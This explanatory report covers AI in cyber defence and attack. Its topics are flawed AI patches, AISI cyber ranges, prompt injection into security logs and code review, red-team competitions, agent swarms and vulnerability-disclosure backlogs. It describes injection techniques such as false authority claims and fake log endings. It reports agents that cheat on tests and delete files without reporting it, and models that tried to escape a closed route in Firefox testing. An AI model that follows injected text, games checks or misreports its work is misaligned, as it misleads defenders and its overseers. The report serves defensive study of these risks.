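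Zhang and colleagues also tested whether AI-written patches work. They gave two basic agents proof of each flaw and asked them for fixes. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Automatic tools checked whether the patched program still built, whether it blocked the original attack and whether it passed its tests. Two people then reviewed the patches that had passed these checks and rejected 20 of 53 (38 percent) from one agent and 26 of 57 (46 percent) from the other.

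Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. Others closed one route to a flaw but left another open, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours along edges. The share of accurate patches ranged from 23 to 100 percent across the finalists' own systems. The more accurate systems generally tested each patch against several attacks, fuzzed the program again or had a model criticise the fix.

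Running the two agents in this test cost about $341 in model fees, while checking their patches took two person-weeks. Writing a fix is now far cheaper than establishing that it is right. Newer models should write better patches, but if every fix still needs an expert to read it, agents will mostly lengthen the queue for that expert, and checking will still slow defenders down.

### The same skills in attack

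The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures similar skills from the attacker's side. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and has models try to break into them. One range represents a weakly defended company that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. On a fixed computing budget, models completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10.

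AISI then spent five months building something harder. The new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier company network, no route in that the designers planted on purpose. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

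| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the public versions may refuse or fail. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The lack of a security team matters most, because fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed in a company with a competent SOC. The range can't show how many of the twelve runs an analyst or an AI agent would have stopped.

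The 12 out of 12 result and the 30 percent gain in closing times can't be compared to show that attackers are winning, because the first is a success rate with nobody defending and the second is a change in speed with an older tool. Still, there is a clear trend for attack on comparable tests, with costs reported, and no similar evidence for defence.

The low cost also helps defenders. At $168 a run, a company could attack a network like this one every week for under $9,000 a year, the kind of continuous testing the National Academies hope will eventually favour defence. AISI tried something similar in a two-week project, in which its staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, but they were security specialists and engineers who knew the platform. A small firm could also afford the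 search but might have nobody to deal with the results.

### Agents that report false success

An agent can also do harm by breaking the rules it was given. AISI defines cheating as going outside the limits of a test or doing something the rules forbid. All five models it checked cheated in cyber tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked the models about this behaviour afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. AISI used another model to detect the cheating and regards its counts as lower bounds because that model misses some cases.

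Cheating distorts the evidence on capability as well. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), published by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Strict instructions and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33 percent to 8.5 percent, but made four of the models cheat more.

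Those tasks involved attacking, whereas the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

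The rates don't carry over directly to a SOC, where many jobs may offer no easy shortcut. The differences between models are more useful, because a buyer often doesn't know which model is inside a security product, and the supplier can change it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. That complicates Hugging Face's advice to keep an open-weight model ready for emergencies, because the model that will always agree to help may also need the closest checking.

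False reports of success weaken a defender even if no attacker touches the agent, because security teams use their own records to decide where to look. Suppose a company has 100 known flaws. Its staff can fix 60 and keep a list of the other 40, so they can watch or disconnect the affected machines. With an agent, the company records 90 fixes, but 9 of them are false. Only 19 flaws remain open instead of 40, so the company is probably safer overall. But 9 of those 19 are missing from the list. If one of them is on the payroll server, the company may have been better off without the agent.

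The same thing can happen in triage, when an agent closes difficult alerts to empty the queue, or in containment, when it reports that it has isolated a machine although the command failed. It can happen without dishonesty, since the patches that passed every automatic check in Zhang and colleagues' test but then failed human review would have produced the same kind of record. The obvious protection is to confirm the result with something the agent can't alter, such as a separate scan of the patched program or the network's record of whether the machine is still connected.

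### An opponent who studies the agent

None of the analyst trials included an attacker who knew about the AI and tried to fool it. The emails in Bono's trial were real phishing, but their senders were presumably trying to fool Microsoft's employees. Zero Energy has a capable attacker but no defenders. A better experiment would put two security teams on such a range, one with an agent and one without, and tell the attacker which team had the agent.

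Bono's invented errors are the closest to this, because a successful manipulation would look much the same to the analyst. Analysts who reviewed those emails caught about half of the errors, but they would catch almost none in the product as Microsoft sells it, because they would never see the emails.

His results also put rough numbers into the break-even model, in which an agent improves detection as long as attackers successfully manipulate it in fewer than (a − h) / a of intrusions. Take h as the 79 percent that unaided analysts caught and a as the 88 percent they caught with an error-free agent. The threshold is then about 10 percent. With the agent that misses a fifth of malicious emails, a is 70 percent, which is below h, so there is no room for manipulation at all. (The gap between 70 and 79 could be chance.)

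But this assumes that the unaided team reads every email, and many teams can't. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 67 percent of security incidents go unresolved. If a team without an agent reads only half of its reported emails, it catches about 40 percent of the malicious ones, and the threshold for the imperfect agent rises to about 44 percent. An overloaded team can therefore benefit from an agent even if attackers fool it quite often, but a team that keeps up with its queue has much less room for such failures.

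## Experiments that attack defenders' AI

Bono invented his agent's mistakes, but other researchers have caused mistakes as an attacker would, by planting text where an AI model will read it. Their experiments measure the share of manipulation attempts that succeed, which is s in the break-even model. This share ranges from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the AI model, the job and how many tries the attacker gets.

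### Instructions hidden in security logs

Anyone who sends a request to a company's website writes part of the company's logs. The log records the requested web address, the browser's self-reported name and any username the visitor typed. An attacker can put an instruction to a language model in one of those fields, so a single request carries both the attack and an instruction to ignore it.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested how well this works. They assumed an attacker with no password or access to the internal network, who knows only that some model will read the logs. For each test, they generated 200 log entries and added a manipulation to each of the 120 that recorded attacks, such as malicious database commands or logins with stolen passwords. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then either labelled the entries, summarised them or recommended a response.

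One kind of manipulation ordered the model to disregard earlier instructions. A second falsely claimed that someone in authority had already cleared the activity. A third imitated the system's formatting to make it look as if the log had ended and a verdict followed. The fourth gave orders that looked like encoded data. Pandey and Bhujang first tried all four kinds on an unprotected model. They then marked every log field as untrusted data that the model should not obey. Finally, they combined this marking with either a filter that removed suspicious phrases or a rule that limited the model to a few fixed answers. The four kinds of manipulation, four levels of protection and three jobs made 48 conditions.

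On average, 26.6 percent of manipulations succeeded against the unprotected model. The figure fell to 17.3 percent with marking, 13.2 percent with marking and the filter, and 11.8 percent with marking and fixed answers. These averages make the protections look better than they are, because they include manipulations that no sensible attacker would choose. The encoded-looking orders failed every time, and the blunt orders never changed a label. An attacker who knew which manipulation worked best in each condition would have had these success rates:

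| Protection | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

False claims of authority hid 68 percent of attacks from the unprotected model when its job was labelling. The model could evidently recognise these attacks, since it caught every one that came with a blunt order. The false claim changed how much weight the model gave the evidence. Limiting the model to fixed answers helped less here than marking alone, probably because the limit affects only the reply, which comes after the model has processed the claim.

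The model did worst at summarising. Imitation formatting spoiled 96 percent of its summaries when the model had no protection. These summaries left the attack out or played it down but hardly ever called it harmless outright, so software that scans the model's output for wrong labels would miss nearly all of these failures. On these results, summarising is the job that most needs checking when a SOC uses AI, even though it looks like a safe first job because a summary changes nothing by itself.

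### Comparing the results with the break-even threshold

In the main break-even example, the agent improves detection if attackers successfully manipulate it in fewer than 25 percent of intrusions. If every intruder used the manipulation that works best against labelling, a team would be worse off with an unprotected agent or one limited to fixed answers, where the success rates are 68 and 33 percent. It would be better off with an agent that had marking alone or marking and the filter, where the rates are 17 and 22 percent. The model and the attacks are the same in every case, so whether the agent helps depends on a modest engineering choice.

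With 120 attacks per condition, sampling error is about 7 to 9 percentage points either way, so only the 68 and 17 percent results are clearly above or below the threshold.

Even the unprotected agent would improve detection if fewer than about 37 percent of intruders tried to manipulate it. In the same example, the threshold is only 11 percent for an agent that can lock accounts and isolate machines. If every intruder tried, all four versions would fail that test.

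Some of the study's limits may make it overstate the risk, and others may make it understate it. GPT-4o mini was already old when the study appeared in May 2026, and newer models are harder to manipulate. The log entries were synthetic, while real logging software often cuts off or rewrites text, which could break a manipulation or help it. The attacker couldn't learn from failures. The model also had no tools, and Pandey and Bhujang expect agents that can search records or take action to give attackers more openings.

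Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from earlier research and checked its predictions against the real model. The simulator predicted that blunt orders would fool an unprotected classifier 92 percent of the time, but in the real test they never did. Findings about prompt injection go out of date quickly, and theirs probably will too.

### Newer models resist better

In tests that include both older and newer models, the newer ones resist attacks much better. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) covers attacks on models that draft compliance documents. The attacks succeeded 55.8 percent of the time against OpenAI's older GPT-4o, 10.7 percent against Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 5, and more than 80 percent against three small open-weight models. Attempts to make Sonnet 5 suppress information, the nearest equivalent to hiding an intrusion, worked 5 percent of the time.

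AI companies report similar progress in the system cards they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injection attempts in the company's own tests, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures fell from about 38 per thousand attempts to about 2. Anthropic announced in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark by Gray Swan. In July Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 had improved more in resistance to injection than in any other area of agent safety.

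These companies choose many of the tests themselves. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra and to run the internal test, so the 99.79 percent partly measures resistance to an attacker Astra had trained against. The Gray Swan benchmark is better evidence because it uses 1,810 attacks from public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed at least once in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios against Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is still a big improvement, though less dramatic than the internal result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that OpenAI's internal percentages count successful attempts in test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in real use.

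A buyer can't assume that a recent product contains one of the stronger models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that attacks compromised 19.6 percent of runs on average across several model families, and no model explicitly refused in more than 1 percent of runs. The small models that companies can run cheaply on their own machines have done far worse. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested nine older open-weight models as banking agents, and attackers hijacked them in 82 to 100 percent of cases. Simple defences barely helped, and one raised the hijacking rate by about a percentage point.

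### What persistence buys

Attacks can succeed in a small share of attempts but against a large share of targets. In a public competition run by Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, in scenarios that involved using tools, writing code or operating a computer screen. An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, left no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

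Despite the 0.5 percent rate, participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as upper bounds for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. Participants also spread their effort unevenly, so small differences between models mean little.

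Results for the next model in the same family show that an attack's success depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts, so a buyer could not judge the model from one setting alone. According to figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had got through in 78.6 percent of cases. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent.

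Repeated attempts also make the best recent figures less reassuring. If each attempt against GPT-6 Astra had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 150 attempts would have about a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker may repeat an approach that can never work, or learn from each failure and improve.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already concluded from its early hijacking experiments that tests should adapt to new defences and allow repeated attempts, because systems fixed against known attacks could still have other weaknesses. CAISI later helped analyse the Gray Swan competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that robustness differed sharply between models and that more capable models were not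 necessarily more robust. It also mentions CAISI's separate evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that agents using them were easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malicious software and giving away login details than agents using leading US models.

### When the attacker is also an AI

By autumn 2026 the strongest models had become hard for human contestants to break. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind then used 16 AI agents, working in pairs, to attack such models. Each agent could make up to 20 attempts per scenario, for a maximum of 320 across the swarm. The agents could see how close each attempt came to succeeding, read each other's notes and build on the best attempts.

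The target model had an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attackers tried to make it call an unrelated tool, such as one that records blood pressure. Most of these actions were harmless. The researchers wanted to know whether a model would follow a stranger's instruction at all, and a model might refuse a harmful one merely because it recognised the harm. The figures below show the percentage of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt:

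| Target model | Older attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Newest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Newest attacker, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon seemed invulnerable until an equally capable model attacked it. Newer models resist attacks better, but they are also better attackers, so an organisation still running last year's model is exposed to attacks from newer ones. As an attacker, Argon was especially good at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task. Among the five attacking models compared, those better at prompt injection were also generally better at exploiting software flaws, so general progress in hacking ability may also improve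 injection.

The last three rows of the table are open-weight models, which matter for emergency planning because a team may have to fall back on one, as Hugging Face did with an earlier version of GLM-5.3. These results suggest that such a model would have almost no resistance to instructions in text written by an intruder. A team could still use it safely to read logs on an isolated machine if they checked its conclusions against the raw records.

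The test favoured the attacker in some ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google adds outside its models, and the swarm received a score after every attempt. In a separate test on an older benchmark, they left those protections on for Gemini 3.6 Flash and used a weaker attacker, which succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. An intruder who plants text in a company's logs normally gets no score and never sees the summary. But an attacker can buy a security product and practise on it in private until something works.

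An attack developed against one AI model may also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on different models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on other models, while attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. These results support Lohn's worry about shared weaknesses, because switching suppliers may not protect an organisation from an attack developed against a stronger model.

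Gray Swan has kept running the competition through 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan has also organised a three-week bug bounty that targets agents in the software that customers use. Its results should be better evidence about deployed products than tests of bare models are.

### Agents that review code

An attacker who wants to put a flaw in a widely used program could submit it openly and try to mislead the AI that reviews it. The Gray Swan competition included such scenarios, in which attackers could plant text in code comments, configuration files or the description of a proposed change. In some, they tried to make the agent insert a backdoor into the program, and in others they tried to make it approve a change while describing only the harmless features.

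Across all coding scenarios, 2.51 percent of attack attempts succeeded, compared with 4.82 percent for agents that used other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training. If so, the lower rate might not carry over to a SOC, whose logs and ticket notes look quite different. More recent figures from Anthropic's documentation, reported by the digital agency Digital Applied (2026), show that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against Fable 5, down from 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8.

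Attackers get feedback from public code review that they don't get when they plant text in a private log. On an open-source project, anyone can submit a change, read the reviewer's response and submit a revised version. One wrong approval can also send a flaw to everyone who installs the program, so even a false approval rate well below 1 percent matters if the agent has the final say.

The competition mostly tested whether planted instructions could redirect an agent. A flaw-finding agent can also fail without following any instruction. For example, it might believe a false comment that another part of the program has already checked some input, and move on. Resistance to hidden commands would not help much, since the comment contains no command. The agent would have to verify the claim in the code itself. Running a proof that a flaw exists protects well against false alarms, but a flaw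 that the agent dismissed never reaches that stage.

### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection completely. *LLM agents security duality* calls the weakness an "instruction boundary collapse" and classes it as a flaw in how agents are built, which would explain why it keeps returning in different products. The log study fits this view, since false authority claims still succeeded 15 percent of the time when fields were marked as untrusted, down from 68 percent.

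The fall in success rates is the best evidence on the other side. An imperfect defence can still be useful, and a manipulation that works once in 500 attempts is a much smaller problem than one that works half the time. However, the swarm results suggest that low rates may last only until attackers improve. Google doesn't rely on better models alone. Its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* rules out a single complete solution, and the company describes its layers of protection as a way to make attacks harder and more expensive.

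People often reply to David C that the weakness can remain as long as agents have few privileges and a person approves anything important. He would largely agree, so the disagreement is about how much harm is still possible with these limits.

OpenAI has some evidence that approval helps. It tested agents on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user first. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent of runs, and unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. For Astra, which caused fewer problems without the policy, the overall rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. These tests measured the agents' own mistakes, not injection. The agent also decided when the policy applied, so an attacker who manipulated it could stop it from asking. A SOC would do better to enforce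 the rule in separate software that blocks the isolation of a critical machine until a person approves.

Such a control works well against harmful actions, but a SOC agent can also do serious damage by recommending no action. The model in the log study had no tools, yet attackers still hid most intrusions from it when it was unprotected. An agent that wrongly decides nothing happened won't ask anyone for approval. If it also writes a plausible summary, the person reading it has no reason to object.

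Some researchers are designing agents in which untrusted text can't determine the next action. For example, a triage agent could choose its searches before it opens a suspicious email. This would stop the email from making the agent search the payroll database. The agent's verdict could still be wrong, because it has to depend on what the email contains.

Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of manipulation inside the model. The agents they hijacked usually obeyed at once, but their internal calculations showed unusual uncertainty. A detector that read those calculations just before each tool call could identify and block many unauthorised actions. It needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. Users of open-weight models do have it, and those models seem to need the most help. However, they tested the detector on small models, and it is designed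 to catch unauthorised actions, so it might miss a misleading verdict.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend controls on verdicts as well. The model should name the specific log fields that support any judgement that an event is harmless, and it should be able to recommend doing nothing only if software can check that evidence. A person should also review the case before the system drops an escalation. These controls would close much of the gap that approval of actions leaves open, but they require a lot of human review, and most of the gain in Bono's trial came from skipping the emails that the agent had cleared. A SOC could instead review all the serious alerts and a random sample of the rest. An attacker would then also have to make the intrusion look minor to the ordinary detection rules, which don't follow instructions hidden in a log.

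## Records of flaws found and fixed

AI vulnerability research leaves a public record, because software makers usually announce the flaws they fix. That record has grown greatly since the spring of 2026. AI is finding many real flaws, much faster than people are fixing them, except where a well-staffed company repairs its own code.

### Firefox

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* puts the monthly figure at 60 to 70 in February and March 2026 and 423 in April. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 271 of April's bugs, which Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about two thirds of them with AI.

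Mozilla's own use of AI therefore accounts for roughly 345 of the 423. The other 78 or so would still be about three times a normal month's total. Mozilla says outsiders are sending in many more reports, and some of those outsiders probably use AI too.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, which means that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. That total is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, and Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash without checking whether an attack would work. The rating is still a sensible way to set priorities.

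Mozilla had tried older models that read the code and guessed at flaws, but they raised too many false alarms. Its current system writes and runs a test for each suspected bug, and discards the suspicion if the test doesn't trigger the bug. People still have to make the repairs, and more than 100 contributed code to the effort. The system's logs also record repeated attempts by the models to escape through a route that Mozilla had already closed with one change to the browser's design. Counts of fixed bugs leave out the dozens that this change may have prevented.

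In May, Mozilla said it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. More had turned up by August, when Mozilla (2026) listed the fixes for Firefox 154 and credited several flaws to outside researchers, including one at OpenAI. If the monthly total fell and stayed down while the search continued at full strength, that would be the first good sign that the bugs were running out. Mozilla's published chart stops at the April peak, so it cannot show whether the total has fallen since.

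### From found to patched

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to extend this work from Firefox, a single program with a paid staff, to much more of the world's important software. The founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. After a month, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The update doesn't give a total for the flaws the partners had fixed.

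Anthropic publishes more about its own search of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
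| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, the number without a patch tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports and patched about 23 flaws a week. At that patching rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

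Some delay is normal because, by convention, a finder gives the software's maker 90 days before publishing details, and many of the reports are newer than that. But the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had all passed the 90-day mark by November. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 967 of them, or 61 percent, would still have had no patch.

The true figure is probably somewhat better, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so some will be false alarms that need no patch. However, Anthropic doesn't count how many users have installed the patches.

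There is a second backlog at Anthropic. By November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. That leaves about 4,100 confirmed flaws, some of them duplicates or already known, that Anthropic had not reported by this route. Anthropic attributes this backlog to limited capacity.

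VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, attributes 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery. Glasswing had led to 126 published entries, a small part of the public total. Google and OpenAI also use their own models to search for flaws. Counts of published flaws don't show how many more are waiting for a patch, which is why Anthropic's dashboard is useful.

### Can the figures be trusted?

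Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the dashboard about five months into the project. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so it may have been out of date. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same flaws.

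In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier wrote that he thought there was "something fishy" about so many flaws and so few patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is standard practice and protects users, but it prevents outsiders from checking most of the findings. The patched flaws are the best evidence, since a maintainer agreed that each one was worth fixing. Glasswing has 629 of these so far, which is still a lot for one search programme.

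### Good reports and worthless ones

Maintainers had good reason to be suspicious of AI. Mozilla says that until a few months before its April release, AI-written bug reports were mostly "unwanted slop". Anyone could produce a plausible report in seconds, but a maintainer might need hours to show that it was wrong. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, attributes the closure of two programmes that paid for bug reports to this kind of overload. One was for curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, and the other was run by the company HackerOne.

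Reports from the best systems are much better, though maintainers and reviewers don't always agree on what counts as a vulnerability. The security firms confirmed 94 percent of the Glasswing findings they reviewed. At curl, only one of five reported findings was confirmed as a vulnerability, according to Garrity's summary of a post by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are very few compared with thousands, but a maintainer knows which parts of a program an attacker can reach, and a hired reviewer may not.

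Accurate reports create work too, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but an average taken that early could include only bugs already patched.

Companies repairing their own code do better than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for scanning and fixing a company's own software, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as the maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers and the slower process of reporting flaws to somebody else. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

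### The load on everyone else

Most organisations never handle bug reports, but they do have to install the fixes. A year ago Microsoft was fixing about 100 flaws a month. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that it fixed 1,093 in November 2026, which took its total for the year past 5,100. October's release fixed more than 1,400. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many. The totals depend on what is included, and *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) counts 142 more flaws in the November release than Krebs does.

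Microsoft packs many Windows fixes into one update, so ten times as many fixes doesn't mean ten times as much work for customers. An office laptop restarts once whether the update contains 50 fixes or 500. But each additional change could break an old program, so a careful company has more to test.

The same growth is visible across the industry. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now expects the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, to gain about 66,000 entries in 2026. Its median forecast in February was 59,427 (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). Trend Micro (2026) gives the 2025 total as a record 48,185, so the new forecast implies growth of about 37 percent.

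AI is only part of the reason for the increase in recorded flaws. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, warns that some of the increase comes from organisations adding old flaws to the catalogue and could fade when they finish. Trend Micro notes that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown.

Defenders now get less help in deciding which entries matter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used to add severity scores and lists of affected products to catalogue entries. According to Tenable (2026), a security company, it limited this in April to flaws that attackers are known to use, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software officially designated as critical. A small firm that runs other software has to work out the risk itself or pay somebody to do it.

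### Are attackers using more flaws?

So far, the number of flaws used in attacks has risen much less than the number found. If AI were mostly arming attackers, the two should be rising together. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws with first evidence of use in attacks in the first half of 2026, which amounted to 1.4 percent of newly published flaws, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), by the small outlet KBY Technologies, shows the same pattern for Microsoft. It puts Microsoft's total flaws for the year to 30 November at 4.7 times the 2025 figure, while the number marked as exploited is 21, down from 23.

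VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3 percent, almost exactly the rate for flaws in general. The low rate is good news, but the data can't show why it is low. AI may be helping defenders fix dangerous flaws before attackers reach them, or it may be finding thousands of flaws that no attacker would have bothered with. Any such record also lags behind actual attacks, because it includes only those that someone has noticed.

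When attackers do use a flaw, they are using it sooner. Google's security company Mandiant measures time to exploit from the release of a patch to the flaw's first known use in an attack. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For 2025, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus seven days, meaning that first use typically came before the patch.

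A few very early attacks can make the average time from patch to attack negative, even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers use one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others 5, 10 and 17 days after theirs. The average is minus seven days, although prompt patching could have blocked three of the four attacks. The real proportion may be similar. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), about 29 percent of the flaws newly seen in attacks in 2025 were already in use on or before the day they were published, up from about 24 percent in 2024.

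That 29 percent is the best argument for AI vulnerability research, because finding a flaw before attackers do can prevent attacks that installing patches faster can't stop, since they begin before a patch exists.

For the other 71 percent, it matters how quickly organisations install the fix, and they got slower in 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied fully fixed 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Meanwhile, the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5, according to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026).

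The fall from 38 to 26 percent may reflect limited capacity more than reduced effort. The median organisation had 11 of these flaws to fix in the earlier year and about 16 in 2025. At those rates, it would have fixed about four in each year. This estimate is crude because it mixes a median with an overall rate, but it fits Abbasi's account in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) of the data his company, Qualys, supplied. He writes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

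AI's recent flaw-finding didn't cause any of this. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data come from before the surge, and Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The figures describe the system that now has to handle ten times as many Microsoft fixes. Verizon (2026) found that exploited flaws were already the starting point for 31 percent of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

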